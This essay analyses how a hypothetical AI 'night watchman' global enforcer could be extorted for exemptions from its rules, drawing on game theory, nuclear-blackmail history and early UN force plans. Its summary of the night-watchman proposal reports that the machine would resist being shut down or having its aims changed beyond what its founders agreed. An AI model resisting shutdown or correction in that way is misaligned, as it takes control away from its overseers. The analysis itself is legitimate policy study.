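# Extortion of a global enforcer for exemptions from its rules

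## What a minimal global enforcer is, and what it means to extort one

A minimal global enforcer is a hypothetical authority with overwhelming force that upholds a few rules worldwide, such as bans on conquest and on weapons of mass destruction, and leaves everything else to the states and people living under it. The idea comes up mainly in writing about what the world should do once artificial intelligence far exceeds human ability, because a sufficiently capable machine might be able to do the job. Extorting the enforcer would mean threatening terrible harm unless it lets the threatener break one of its rules. Hardly anyone has written about this exact problem. The closest material is in game theory, the history of nuclear threats and of institutions under pressure, and the philosophy of deterrence, and applying it to an enforcer requires care.

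### Where the idea comes from

The broadest version is the "singleton", which Bostrom (2005) defined in *What is a Singleton?* as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency can prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, and it has effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxation and territory. A world dictatorship, a democratic world republic or a friendly superintelligent machine would all qualify. Bostrom also imagined a machine that people would hardly notice from day to day, a "subtle enforcer" of background conditions such as security, which is close to a minimal enforcer. Under his definition, the agency can protect itself but not necessarily the things it cares about. For example, someone might still be able to burn the cities of a ruler whom nobody can overthrow. Bostrom adds that a machine singleton would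 have to be strong enough that nobody could thwart its plans. That assumption rules out extortion, so the problem only arises for somewhat weaker enforcers.

The "minimal" part comes from the American philosopher Robert Nozick, who defended the "night-watchman state" in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy*, this state protects rights of life, liberty, property and contract, and does not redistribute income, make people moral or save them from themselves. Some anarchists opposed Nozick because they thought even a state this limited was too much. They objected in part, according to Essential Scholars (2023), that people have no recourse when the agency that protects them violates their rights.

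*A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* applies Nozick's idea of a watchman to relations between states. The post, by an AI alignment researcher, came out of a week at the research organisation Forethought. ASI stands for artificial superintelligence, a system well beyond human ability. The proposal is meant for a time when the United States and China are racing towards ASI, people expect it within a year or two, war looks possible, and researchers have more or less worked out how to make AI systems trustworthy. A leading power or a coalition would then build one ASI with the narrow job of keeping the peace, perhaps as the main part of a US–China treaty.

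A minimal global enforcer would do somewhat more than its name suggests. It would stop invasions, genocide and large-scale bioterrorism, while leaving one-off murders to ordinary police. It would either prevent anyone from building a rival ASI or audit the rival to make sure it was safe. It would resist attempts to shut it down or change its aims in any way its founders had not agreed on. It would prevent premature claims to space, early lock-in of authoritarian rule, and what the author calls underhanded negotiation tactics.

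The author expects peacekeeping to be fairly easy, because the night watchman will be by far the most capable AI and will make sure it stays that way. If Russia prepares to invade Poland, the machine tells Russia that it will fail, "because I'm way more powerful than you". If Russia invades anyway, the machine destroys its weapons without injuring anybody. Amending the rules or retiring the machine would take a consensus of the world's major powers, and the wording would not name today's powers, so that it does not lock them in. This procedure could itself become a target for pressure. For unclear cases, the author suggests that the machine simulate an agreed panel of people, or work out a fair bargain between the powers, weighted by how much power each has. Weighting by power is awkward because the ability to wreck things is a kind of power.

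The night-watchman post lists extortion among underhanded tactics, giving the example of the United States threatening to draw a bunch of pictures of Muhammad unless Muslim countries sign a deal. This covers threats that one country makes against another, but the post contains no instruction for a threat against the night watchman. Suppose Russia responds to the warning about Poland by saying that it has hidden a pathogen in forty cities and will release it unless its tanks are let through. The night watchman is powerful enough to win a tank battle, but it isn't obvious that its power would resolve this threat. A commenter on the post raised the related worry that war is the last resort behind today's negotiations, so if the night watchman bans war, a lot depends on what replaces it. Threats against the night watchman are one possible replacement.

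### Alice, Bob and the enforcer

Tobias Baumann's essay *Factors of extortion scenarios* gives a simple example of extortion. Alice and Bob each have $10,000 and value every dollar equally. Alice has a button that destroys all of Bob's money and costs her $500 to press. She threatens to press it unless Bob sends her $1,000.

| What happens | Alice ends with | Bob ends with |
|---|---|---|
| Alice makes no threat | $10,000 | $10,000 |
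| Alice threatens, Bob pays | $11,000 | $9,000 |
| Bob refuses, Alice presses the button | $9,500 | $0 |
| Bob refuses, Alice backs down | $10,000 | $10,000 |

Bob should pay if he thinks the chance that Alice will press the button is more than one in ten, because paying leaves him with a certain $9,000, while refusing leaves him with $10,000 only if she backs down. But once Bob has refused, pressing the button costs Alice $500 and gains her nothing. If she has no other reason to press it, and Bob knows this, he has little reason to pay.

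A threat is credible when others expect the threatener to carry it out, and Alice's threat, as it stands, is not credible. She needs a commitment, which is an arrangement made in advance that prevents her from backing down or makes backing down worse for her than carrying out the threat. For example, she might put the button on a timer that she cannot stop. Bob can commit himself too. Baumann mentions a potential victim who publicly announces that she will never give in, so that she would lose credibility as well as money if she did.

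Baumann defines extortion as a threat to make someone worse off than under a "default option" unless they hand something over, where carrying out the threat usually leaves the threatener worse off, or at least no better off. He admits that the default is vague, but suggests it might be what a person would have done if simply pursuing their own interests.

A global enforcer can be in Bob's position. A state wants to annex its neighbour, but the rules forbid conquest. This state, the extorter, cannot outfight the enforcer, but it has hostages, meaning anything it can destroy that matters to the enforcer or to the enforcer's principals (the people or states who set the mandate and can amend it). The hostages might be the extorter's own citizens, a power grid, or digital minds running on servers in its territory. If the extorter can do harm on a civilisational scale, probably ruining itself in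 the process, it has a doomsday capability. It wants an exemption, a standing permission to do what the rules forbid to others, rather than $1,000. An exemption is one kind of concession, meaning anything the enforcer grants because of a threat; a ransom and a postponed inspection are others. If the enforcer refuses, the extorter has to decide on execution, meaning whether to carry out the harm, just as Alice has to decide about the button.

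An exemption is harder for the enforcer to value than $1,000 is for Bob. It continues after the danger has passed, and most of the harm falls on the neighbour and on everyone else who was counting on the rule. The enforcer is also risking other people's lives under a mandate that other people wrote, whereas Bob was risking his own money. But Bob can only pay or refuse, while an authority with overwhelming force might get to the button first.

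### What does not count as extortion

States have many ways to get out of rules, and most of them are not extortion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on coercion gives a test for telling threats from offers. Every conditional proposal has one outcome if the recipient accepts and another if the recipient refuses. The test compares the outcome the recipient likes less with a baseline, which is how things would stand without the proposal. A passer-by who refuses a robber gets hurt, which is worse than what normally happens to people who keep their valuables, so the robber is making a threat. A customer who turns down a holiday package is no worse off than if the salesman had never proposed it, so the salesman is making an offer.

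Lobbying is clearly not extortion under this test. If a government asks the principals for an exemption, with arguments or a promise of better trade, and they refuse, they are no worse off than before. Some proposals combine an offer with a threat, and philosophers call these "throffers". For example, a state might promise a cure if it gets its way and threaten an epidemic if it does not. A throffer counts as a threat under this test because refusing it leaves the recipient worse off than before.

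Open resistance involves no proposal. An army that simply marches, or a laboratory that hides its weapons, is testing what the enforcer can do, and superior power is a decent defense against this. In practice force and threats often come together, as when police officers handcuff someone and also give orders. An invader could resist the enforcer by marching, then extort it by using hostages to keep it from reversing the result.

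Warnings are harder to classify. Anderson argues in *On the Immorality of Threatening* that a credible bluff is likely to be more wrongful than a deliberately false warning about some other source of harm, and wrongful in a different way. The source of the harm also matters for the enforcer. Suppose a government says that its hospitals will lose power if the enforcer closes an illegal reactor. This is a warning if the hospitals really depend on the reactor, but a threat if the government would cut off their power itself to make its point. Automating the harm does not turn a threat into a warning. If a weapon fires by itself whenever the enforcer intervenes, its owner may say truthfully that he no longer controls it, but he gave up control in order to get something.

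Hard bargaining over whether to join comes closest to extortion without being extortion. Baumann notes that the two have the same payoff structure, since in both, two parties haggle over the terms for avoiding an outcome that is worse for both. They differ in the baseline. *Coercion* (2026), a university ethics handout, gives the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's example of a merchant who raises his prices. His customers are worse off than before, but he has only made them a poorer offer. A state that will submit to an enforcer only on good terms looks a lot like the merchant.

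It looks less like him if it also obstructs whatever the others might build without it. David Zimmerman, whose view the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes, imagines an island where an employer offers a destitute person work for a pittance while preventing anyone from building a boat. Zimmerman calls the offer coercive even though the pittance is better than starving, because he thinks the right comparison is with the person's prospects if the employer had not interfered.

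When the enforcer tells Russia to turn its tanks back or lose them, Baumann would class the threat as retaliation rather than extortion, because it responds to a harmful act and most agents are better off in a world with retaliation. The enforcer would also have a reason to destroy the tanks even if it had announced nothing, because they are about to invade Poland. But a state that never agreed to the enforcer could fairly ask why the enforcer's rules should set the baseline, which is much the same complaint the anarchists had against Nozick.

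### Two founding bargains

Nozick described the baseline as the "normal or natural or expected course of events", and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that every one of those words is ambiguous. In his example, a slave owner who beats a slave every day proposes to skip today's beating if the slave does some task. This is an offer on a predictive baseline (what would in fact have happened) but a threat on a moral baseline (what ought to happen). Nozick would use whichever baseline the recipient prefers. Alan Wertheimer, who wrote the standard book on coercion, uses the moral one and asks whether the proposer would leave the recipient worse off than the recipient ought to be. The choice of baseline matters for bargains that states strike before an enforcer exists.

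*A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* prefers that China never invade Taiwan, but accepts that the founders might have to include an explicit carve-out to get China to join, which it finds sad but perhaps necessary. The carve-out would be an exemption from the ban on conquest. Whether it would also be a concession depends on what China says it will do otherwise. If China would merely stay out, the predictive baseline is a world without an enforcer, in which China can already attack Taiwan at its own risk. Measured against that baseline, the other powers lose nothing they had, and China is just bargaining hard. The moral baseline gives different answers for different parties. The United States has no right to China's signature, but Taiwan does, on most views, have a right not to be invaded, so China's proposal leaves Taiwan worse off than it ought to be however the others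 reply.

Suppose instead that China says it will bomb the data centres before anyone can finish the machine. This is plausible, since the same author thinks that powers falling behind might start a nuclear war rather than let an enemy gain a decisive advantage. Baumann's default option is the useful baseline here. China is giving a warning if it would strike anyway, out of fear, but it is extorting the founders if it would strike only to back up its demand about Taiwan. The two would look much the same from outside, and China would have every reason to pretend it was acting out of fear.

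The author defends such compromises by comparing them with the US Constitution, whose framers compromised on the slave trade because the states preferred many possible deals to having no union. The comparison fits in a way the author may not have intended, because the enslaved people harmed by that deal had no part in negotiating it.

The veto on the United Nations Security Council is a real founding bargain between states. Any of the five permanent members can block the Council's substantive decisions, including the use of force against itself, and has to abstain only in votes on the peaceful settlement of its own disputes. In effect, the great powers are subject to the rules but exempt from enforcement. *The San Francisco Conference and the Evitable UN Vetoes* (James 2023) shows that the great powers disagreed about the veto less than people tend to think. Stalin held out for a veto even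 where a power was a party to the matter, and the Americans and British resisted him for a while. But the political leaders of all four sponsoring governments wanted a veto in nearly all other cases.

The smaller states objected that a veto violated the sovereign equality that the wartime declarations had proclaimed. James describes the great powers' position as no veto, no United Nations. Senator Tom Connally of the American delegation told the other delegates that they could go home and report that they had defeated the veto, but they would also have to report that they had torn up the charter. He then ripped a copy of the draft to shreds in front of them. At another point he blurted out that the United States could just make an alliance with Britain and Russia. The committee approved the veto by 30 votes to 2, with 15 abstentions.

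Compared with having no organisation at all, the great powers' demand for a veto was hard bargaining. The sponsors compared it instead with the League of Nations, the UN's failed predecessor. In a joint statement, reprinted in the UN's record of practice under the Charter, they argued that the veto was no new right, since permanent members of the League's Council had always had one, and that nobody could expect them to take on a duty to act on decisions they had not agreed to. But the League comparison also counts against them, because the other members of its Council had a veto too, and the new system took it away. Compared with sovereign equality, the demand looks much more like a threat.

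Connally's performance is harder to classify. President Truman later wrote that no arrangement without a veto would have passed the Senate. If so, Connally was warning the delegates about the Senate, although as a senator he was part of the danger. It would have been extortion if the Americans had preferred a charter without a veto to no charter at all, since wrecking the conference would then have been a harm they had no other reason to inflict. But James collects evidence that American politicians were enthusiastic about the veto for its own sake, so hard bargaining seems the fairer description.

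Once an enforcer is operating, the two baselines mostly coincide, because people under it both expect the ban on conquest to hold and are entitled to have it hold. If a state with a hidden pathogen asked in the tenth year for its own version of the Taiwan clause, it would be proposing to leave those people worse off by either baseline. The predictive baseline would fail only if such demands became routine. The extorter could then, like Nozick's slave owner, present another year without an epidemic as a favour.

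## How hostages and doomsday capabilities give a weaker agent leverage

An enforcer that could defeat every army on earth might still be unable to stop a cornered government from killing a million of its own citizens. Overwhelming strength does much less to determine who would survive a war than who would win it, so a weaker agent can bargain over people's survival.

### Taking things and hurting people

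The economist Thomas Schelling, who wrote about nuclear strategy during the Cold War, distinguished brute force from the power to hurt in *The Diplomacy of Violence*. Brute force takes or holds something regardless of what the opponent wants, while the power to hurt works by making the opponent prefer to give in rather than suffer. A bulldozer can push through a crossroads whether or not the other drivers agree, but someone in an ordinary car can only threaten a crash that would damage both vehicles and hope the other driver cares enough about his own to stop.

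A stronger army makes a weaker one less useful, because two armies cannot both overrun each other. But two sides can both hurt each other, and the suffering on one side does not reduce the suffering on the other. Schelling pointed out that nobody doubted the Russians might destroy Chicago, even though nobody believed they could take it from the United States.

In the example of Russia invading Poland, the enforcer is strong enough to defeat the tanks, but its strength doesn't remove the extorter's access to people in the forty cities where the pathogen is already hidden. The French army had a similar problem in Algeria. According to Schelling, it kept trying to turn the war into a contest of strength by killing the nationalists or keeping them away from their victims, but it couldn't because the nationalists lived among the people they were attacking. French troops eventually tried inflicting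 pain themselves, and that failed too.

An enforcer with very good sensors might do better than the French. Its strength also helps indirectly, since an extorter has to consider the consequences it will face afterwards. But a weaker agent may still be able to pressure an enforcer that nobody can defeat.

Extortion requires more than the ability to hurt people. The victim has to know what the threatener wants and believe that complying will prevent the harm. Schelling adds that the two sides' interests cannot be completely opposed. For example, an enforcer has nothing to offer a cult that only wants everyone dead, even if the cult could do terrible damage.

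### What an extorter could threaten

People are the obvious hostages. Schelling recounts that Genghis Khan at first exterminated the peoples he defeated, but later found it more useful to march captive women, children and old men ahead of his army as the first victims of any resistance. A modern government could threaten its own citizens without capturing them first. It would need only police and soldiers willing to follow orders, not an illegal weapon, so an inspector would find little in advance. Threatening people abroad takes more preparation and makes more enemies. Baumann suggests in *Factors of extortion scenarios* that a threat against something many agents value is less likely to work if they can all retaliate.

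Digital minds would make unusually convenient hostages, assuming that computer programs can have experiences that matter morally. Their owner could copy them, so the number of hostages would depend only on how many computers he had. He could run them fast enough to inflict what felt like years of suffering in an afternoon. In a sealed building, he could do this without anyone outside knowing whether there were a billion minds or none. But he has to convince the enforcer that the hostages exist and can suffer, and secrecy makes that harder. Backups kept elsewhere would weaken a threat to delete the minds, but they would not undo torture.

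Power grids, undersea cables and satellites are easier to find and damage, but the extorter usually depends on them too. Some shared systems matter only in an emergency. *Existential Terrorism* (Kallenborn and Ackerman, 2023) describes "existential spoilers", attacks that sabotage humanity's protection against some other disaster. In one example, a terrorist sympathiser inside NASA delays a mission to deflect an asteroid. Spoiling takes far less skill than building a world-ending weapon, but it only works if the disaster is close and nobody has time to repair the damage. An extorter who threatened such an attack would have leverage as long as the danger lasted.

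The enforcer's hardware is another target. An AI enforcer would run on chips that need buildings, electricity and spare parts, most of which would be in some country's territory. A host government could threaten to cut the power. Bostrom's singleton is immune to this threat by definition, but the first enforcer built may not be. Losing the enforcer would bring back the wars it had been preventing, so its principals have a reason to make concessions to protect it.

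The most extreme lever is a device that would kill nearly everyone, including its owner.

### Threats that would also kill the extorter

An extorter who destroyed the world would die too, so they have a far worse version of Alice's problem with the button. Almost anyone would rather live without an exemption than die, and the enforcer knows this.

Herman Kahn, an American nuclear strategist, described the most drastic way around the problem in *On Thermonuclear War* (1960). His hypothetical Doomsday Machine is a device deep underground, built only to destroy all human life. A computer connected to sensors around the country sets it off if, say, five nuclear bombs explode over the United States. The owner makes the choice when he switches the machine on, so nobody has to choose death during a crisis. Kahn thought the machine was a bad idea even for deterrence, because a single failure would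 kill everyone automatically.

A threat can also work by creating only a risk of death. Schelling (1980), in *Threat That Leaves Something to Chance*, imagines two people in a rowing boat. If one says he will drown them both unless the other rows, the other won't believe him, but will be more impressed if he starts rocking the boat so that it might tip over.

A threat is easier to believe if carrying it out would only risk the extorter's death rather than guarantee it. Suppose an extorter values its survival at 1,000 and an exemption at 100. It would never trade its life for the exemption. But a 5% chance of dying is an expected loss of only 50, so it could sensibly run that risk if it expected the enforcer to give in.

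Schelling's ideal device for gaining this kind of leverage is a little black box with a roulette wheel inside. The wheel spins once a day, and if a particular number comes up, the box sets off a total war. The owner can't stop it, and it keeps running until the other side meets his demands. The threat doesn't depend on his willingness to start a war, because he has no further decision to make. The daily chance of war has to be fairly low so that the other side has time to comply. A week without war doesn't discredit the threat, because the next spin carries the same risk.

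Schelling also applied the idea to a weak country facing a strong one. In his example, a European state with a small nuclear force tells the Soviet Union to leave Hungary or suffer terrible damage. The Soviets ignore the threat because an attack would be suicidal for the state. So the state threatens to send one missile a day over Soviet territory, and then starts doing it. Each missile carries a random device that will explode the warhead somewhere unless the Soviets shoot it down.

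A global enforcer would presumably be much better than the Soviet Union at shooting down missiles, so an extorter would need to hide its device or booby-trap it. But the extorter also has to prove that the device exists, that it works, and that it has no off switch. From each piece of proof, the enforcer learns something about how to find and disable the device. A nuclear power in the Cold War could let its enemies count its missiles without losing them, but a small extorter facing a far more intelligent opponent might lose its device by revealing that much.

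The uncertain element can be a person. Schelling, in *The Art of Commitment*, mentions serious suggestions for giving German troops direct control of nuclear weapons, on the theory that they would be less reluctant than the Americans to use them and that Soviet leaders knew it. An extorter could likewise give its weapons to its most fanatical officer. Outsiders can also exploit automatic systems. Kallenborn and Ackerman worry that terrorists could start a nuclear war by tricking an early-warning system or a "Dead Hand" retaliation system like the one Russia ostensibly uses. If an extorter wires a device to fire whenever the enforcer intervenes, a group that wants the catastrophe only has to fake an intervention.

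The extorter also benefits if the enforcer has to make the next move. Schelling distinguishes deterrent threats, which keep someone from starting something, from compellent threats, which make someone act or stop. A driver who parks across a road leaves the decision to collide to the next driver, who has to arrange a collision himself if he wants the parked car to move. *Credible Commitments* similarly describes deterrence as setting a trip wire and leaving the next move to the opponent, with no time limit.

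An extorter that asks the principals to sign a standing permission for conquest has to compel them to act. One that annexes its neighbour overnight, and rigs a device to go off if the enforcer reverses the annexation, only has to deter others from acting. If nobody dares to reverse the annexation, the extorter has something close to an exemption, even though no one granted it. The enforcer therefore has a strong interest in stopping the annexation before it is complete.

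### When conceding looks better than refusing

Baumann suggests that extortion works well only if three rough conditions hold to a sufficient extent:

- The threatener could gain a lot compared with what it could lose.
- The target could save only a little by refusing successfully, compared with what it could lose by refusing.
- The threat would do much more damage to the target than to the threatener.

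Alice's threat to Bob meets all three. She stands to gain $1,000 and risks $500. Refusing to pay would save Bob $1,000 if she backed down, but if she pressed the button, he would lose $9,000 more than he would have by paying. The button destroys $10,000 of his money and $500 of hers, a ratio of 20 to 1.

Counterthreats lower the damage ratio. Baumann gives Bob a button of his own, which destroys $2,000 of Alice's money and $1,000 of Bob's, and supposes that Bob is certain to press it if Alice presses hers. Alice now risks $2,500 to gain $1,000, and the ratio falls from 20 to 4.4. An enforcer can make the strongest counterthreat, since it could remove an extorter's government within hours. This should deter most governments from threatening a power grid, but it will do little to deter someone whose threat already involves their own death.

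By Baumann's conditions, a doomsday device is a bad tool for extortion, because its owner would lose everything if it went off and would suffer about as much as anyone else. But these losses only help the enforcer if they make the threat less likely to be carried out. If the enforcer believes that the black box is real and that nobody can stop it, the owner's losses don't affect whether the enforcer should give in.

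The decision then comes down to a short calculation, at least if the enforcer expects to face the threat only once. Let H be the harm from execution and E the cost of the exemption, in the same units. Let r be the probability of execution if the enforcer refuses, and c the probability if it concedes. The expected losses are:

- refusing: r × H
- conceding: c × H + E

Conceding looks better when qH > E, where q is r − c, the probability of execution that refusing adds.

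Suppose that q is 0.05, H is 1,000 and E is 30. Refusing adds an expected loss of 50, and conceding brings a loss of 30, so the enforcer should concede. If conceding would remove the danger completely, the enforcer would be giving in to an extorter who is 95% likely to be bluffing. Refusing and conceding are equally bad when q is 0.03.

Small changes can make refusing the better choice. If the enforcer can evacuate enough people to halve H, the expected loss from refusing falls to 25, less than the 30 it would lose by conceding. If it instead finds some of the weapons and cuts q to 0.02, the expected loss falls to 20. An extorter that might carry out the threat even after getting its way has less leverage, because q is only the amount by which refusing raises the chance that the threat is carried out. If that chance is 9% either way, q is zero, and the enforcer would lose 30 by conceding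 without reducing the risk.

With the black box, the enforcer's choice also depends on how long it expects the search to take. If the box carries a 1% risk each week, holding out for two weeks means an expected loss of about 20, and holding out for five weeks means about 49. An enforcer that expects to find the box within two weeks should refuse, and one that expects to need five should concede. This assumes that the box stops posing a risk as soon as the enforcer concedes. Only the remaining time matters, so an enforcer that has held out for a month and is now days from finding the box has no reason to give in.

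The reasoning so far assumes a single threat. Baumann notes that giving in can lead to losses far larger than the amount demanded if it encourages other people to make threats, and E would have to include those losses. H is also much harder to estimate than the example implies, and if it is nearly infinite, conceding looks right even when q is absurdly small.

### What a narrow mandate changes

A minimal enforcer is immune to some threats that would work on an ordinary government, because it cares about fewer things. A threat to burn down the Louvre gives it no reason to give in if it has no instructions about museums. If it has no treasury, it also can't pay a ransom. Baumann similarly suggests that potential victims accumulate resources that are useless to threateners, such as knowledge, instead of flexible ones such as money.

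But an extortionist can also read the mandate to learn what to threaten. An enforcer that exists to prevent mass death will take a threat of mass death seriously, and it may have to choose between two of its own rules. Stopping the tanks from entering Poland would uphold the ban on conquest but might set off the biological attack that the enforcer also exists to prevent. If its instructions are to minimize total catastrophe, it will give up Poland whenever it expects more harm from resisting than from giving in, and anyone who can read the instructions can work out how large a threat to make.

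The enforcer's designers could instead tell it to stop every invasion, whatever anyone threatens to do in response. A threat would then gain the extorter nothing, but if someone carried one out anyway, it could kill millions. The choice between these two instructions affects the enforcer's exposure to extortion more than the number of rules it enforces does.

A machine enforcer's short mandate doesn't bind the governments behind it. They can amend its rules, and they care about their voters, their treasuries and museums such as the Louvre. An extorter who gets nowhere with the machine can threaten these to press the governments for an exemption.

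### Have nuclear threats won concessions?

Nuclear-armed states have been able to use their weapons to threaten other states since 1945. *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail* (Sechser and Fuhrmann, 2013) examined more than 200 military threats made between 1918 and 2001 to force another state to give something up or change its behaviour. States with nuclear weapons got their way about a fifth of the time, and states without them about a third of the time. After adjusting for other differences between the cases, there was no sign that nuclear weapons made such threats more successful.

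They argue that a demand is more likely to work if the threatener could seize the thing in dispute, or could carry out the threat with little harm to itself. Nuclear weapons are poorly suited to both, because they destroy territory instead of capturing it, and using them would bring enormous harm on the user. An extorter with a doomsday device would face worse versions of both problems.

In *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve*, Matthew Kroenig (2013) found more value in nuclear weapons than Sechser and Fuhrmann did. Across 52 pairs of opposing states in crises between nuclear powers, the side with the larger arsenal was more likely to prevail. The studies disagree partly because Sechser and Fuhrmann looked only at demands for change, while Kroenig asked who came out ahead in a crisis, which includes states that held on to what they had. Kroenig's result still favours the stronger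 side, so it gives little encouragement to an extorter facing a global enforcer.

Both datasets miss cases where a government quietly gives way because it can guess what a nuclear-armed neighbour would do, since nobody records a threat.

Russia's invasion of Ukraine is the closest recent case of a state using nuclear threats to shield a conquest. On 24 February 2022, Vladimir Putin warned that countries which interfered would face consequences they had never encountered, and a few days later he put Russia's nuclear forces on higher alert. NATO governments did not send troops to fight or try to close Ukraine's airspace, and the United States long withheld some longer-range weapons. But Western countries did supply tanks, missiles and eventually fighter aircraft. Ukraine also retook the city of Kherson weeks after Russia had declared the region its own, and Russia did not use a nuclear weapon.

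So the warnings probably helped to keep other armies out, but they did not make Ukraine surrender or its supporters stop helping. It is hard to say how much they contributed, because Western governments had many other reasons to avoid war with Russia. But the pattern fits Schelling's view that deterring is easier than compelling. Wars between states are a limited guide to what would happen with an enforcer, because it would have a much larger military advantage over its opponents than NATO has, and a duty to intervene that NATO did not have towards Ukraine.

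### Could a small group do it?

The enforcer can watch a few dozen governments if only large states can build doomsday capabilities, but it has to watch far more people if a dozen of them with a laboratory can do it. Kallenborn and Ackerman concluded in 2023 that the likelihood of terrorists causing existential harm was extremely low in the near to medium term, though not zero. By existential harm they mean human extinction or a global collapse of civilisation.

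They think that engineered microbes are the only existing weapon terrorists could plausibly use to do this on their own, because microbes copy themselves and can spread from person to person. Traditional microbiology would probably not be enough, since there are serious natural and medical barriers to a disease that kills everyone. Newer techniques require less skill. By 2017 a group at the University of Alberta, with funding from a small American company, had synthesised horsepox, a relative of smallpox that is harmless to humans. Some experts think the danger is overblown because technical obstacles persist, while others think somebody is almost certain to make such a weapon.

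Nuclear weapons are less promising for a small group. Terrorists could not plausibly steal or build enough bombs to threaten humanity, so they would have to trick states into using theirs. Kallenborn and Ackerman consider this possible but unreliable, because it depends on political leaders reacting in particular ways at a tense moment.

An extorter has an easier task than the terrorists Kallenborn and Ackerman describe. It doesn't need to be able to kill everyone, because a credible threat to one large city might be enough to win an exemption. Recruitment may also be easier. Kallenborn and Ackerman are somewhat reassured that a plot to end the world needs several members who all want that outcome, but members of an extortion plot can tell themselves that the enforcer will give in and nobody will get hurt.

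Unlike the terrorists, the extorter has to persuade someone. According to the US Department of Energy, there had been 75 attempts at nuclear blackmail against the United States by 1981, and only a handful were serious. A small group that announces a doomsday device should therefore expect the enforcer's initial estimate of q to be low.

The 2023 assessment may not hold once the world is ready to build a global enforcer. The same advances in AI that would make the enforcer possible could also help a small group with the biology, unless someone keeps the group from using the relevant systems. Kallenborn and Ackerman say that a terrorist with a superintelligent machine could cause existential harm, and that they cannot judge how likely this is without knowing what it takes to build such a machine. If the enforcer stops others from building rival superintelligences, as the night-watchman proposal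 intends, it also removes some of this danger.

### Early plans for an armed United Nations

People began working on a version of this problem around the time the first atomic bombs were built. *Atoms for Police* (Musto 2020) traces the idea of an international nuclear force to May 1944, when James Conant, the president of Harvard and a senior figure in the American bomb project, wrote an informal plan by hand. An international commission would keep an arsenal in Canada, with an air force and 10,000 men pledged to prevent anyone from seizing it. The guards could bomb any country that tried to take control of the arsenal, even the United States or Canada. Conant kept the plan to himself. By October 1945 he worried that "some ideology or some leader" would capture the guards, and he wanted any such force to have only enough bombs to destroy a few cities.

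Harold Stassen, a former governor of Minnesota, publicly proposed a more detailed scheme in November 1945. The United States would give the UN 25 atomic bombs, five at each of five bases around the world, and production would then stop everywhere. No country could supply more than a fifth of the personnel. Stassen argued that if the world simply banned the bomb, even a small country that cheated could extort submission from the major powers, because it could hurt them without running a comparable risk. With the UN's bombs spread over five bases, no outlaw could hope to destroy them all in a surprise attack.

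Stassen's UN force would have been dispersed for protection and would have relied on retaliation to enforce the rules. Harold Urey, a Nobel Prize-winning scientist who had worked on the bomb, pointed out that bombing illegal weapons factories in the United States would kill large numbers of innocent people and unite the whole country against the UN. The physicist Leo Szilard told the Senate that a weapon for destroying cities "is not a police weapon". In effect, the force would have held the lawbreaker's population hostage, and a government willing to threaten its own people may not be much deterred when someone else threatens them. The night-watchman machine, which destroys weapons without injuring anyone, would avoid Urey's objection if it worked as intended.

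Urey also feared that "some Hitler" would get hold of the UN's bombs, and more bases would mean more places to try. The British prime minister, Clement Attlee, worried that any permanent member of the Security Council could use its veto to protect itself or a small aggressor it favoured, leaving nobody with the authority to act. An extorter protected by such a veto wouldn't need hostages to escape enforcement.

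Stassen tried again in 1956, as President Eisenhower's adviser on disarmament. This time each nuclear power would keep its squadron on its own soil, with its own crews, and the UN could use a squadron only if the country that supplied it voted in favour. Nobody could seize such a force, but it would be useless against the countries that owned it. Stassen conceded that the proposal might be "largely symbolic". The Kennedy administration briefly included a nuclear-armed UN in its plans for general disarmament, but dropped the idea after the Soviet Union and the public opposed it.

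By then other writers were arguing about where to base an international force. *Character and Mission of a United Nations Peace Force* (1965) describes a proposal by Grenville Clark and Louis Sohn, two American advocates of world law, to put the main bases on easily defended islands and peninsulas. Later suggestions included Iceland, Malta and Ceylon, and the twelve most populous countries would have no bases. The article favors Schelling's idea of stationing the force inside the large industrial countries. The force would then already be close to the factories that could rearm a state, but also within reach of any government that wanted to take it hostage.

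The article also says that no state should be able to seriously weaken the force by withholding facilities or materials. An AI enforcer would therefore need its own supply of chips and electricity, or suppliers in so many countries that it could manage without any one of them. The first option would make the enforcer a large industrial power, with a much larger role than a night watchman's.

Schelling began *Strategic Problems of an International Armed Force* (1963) by warning readers not to expect much success in finding an ideal strategy for such a force. He also noted that NATO could not acknowledge or plan for certain contingencies because they were too politically sensitive. An enforcer would have the same difficulty planning for extortion by one of its own principals, because that principal would have to approve the plan.

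### Taking the leverage away beforehand

Conceding looks better than refusing only when qH is greater than E, so lowering q or H before a threat arrives makes refusing easier. The table gives rough judgements about what would weaken each kind of threat and how much monitoring the enforcer would have to do.

| Target or weapon | What would weaken the threat | What the enforcer would have to watch |
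|---|---|---|
| People in other countries | Vaccines, clean indoor air, early detection of outbreaks | Sewage and hospital samples; laboratories too, if it wants to find a weapon before release |
| The extorter's own citizens | Open borders and safe routes out | Troop and police movements inside every country |
| Digital minds | Backups elsewhere, limits on secret data centres | The programs that large data centres run |
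| Shared infrastructure | Spare parts, duplicate routes, local power supplies | Almost nothing |
| The enforcer's hardware | Many sites in many countries, several suppliers | The surroundings and staff of each site |
| A doomsday device | Discovery during construction, control of key materials, shelters | Potentially any place where someone could build one |

Measures that lower H mostly require little surveillance. Good air filters and a stock of vaccines make a city less useful as a hostage, and providing them doesn't require monitoring private communications. Measures that lower q by finding the weapon are much more intrusive. A nuclear arsenal needs big, conspicuous facilities, but looking for a vial in forty cities could mean searching homes, and looking for digital hostages could mean inspecting private computers. An enforcer with these powers would no longer be minimal, and others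 would have more reason to seize it.

This is a reason for a minimal enforcer to rely on defences as far as possible and reserve intrusive searches for the few weapons that no defence works well against. The enforcer might not build the defences itself, since tasks like stocking vaccines go beyond its minimal role. Baumann points out that measures against extortion are a public good, so everyone is tempted to leave them to others, and the most vulnerable will tend to contribute the most. The principals could address this by making a minimum level of protection a condition of membership.

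Defences can also help the extortionist. If one government alone builds deep shelters for its whole population, its threat to release a plague is no longer suicidal, and by Baumann's conditions its leverage increases. Defences work best when everyone gets them at about the same time, or when the likely victims get them first.

Offering a ruler a safe way to surrender requires no surveillance. A ruler who expects to die whether or not he carries out his threat has little reason to hold back. If he could hand over the weapon and live out his life in comfortable exile, he would have something to lose by using it. Schelling makes the same point about threats in general, which work only if the person threatened can avoid the pain by complying.

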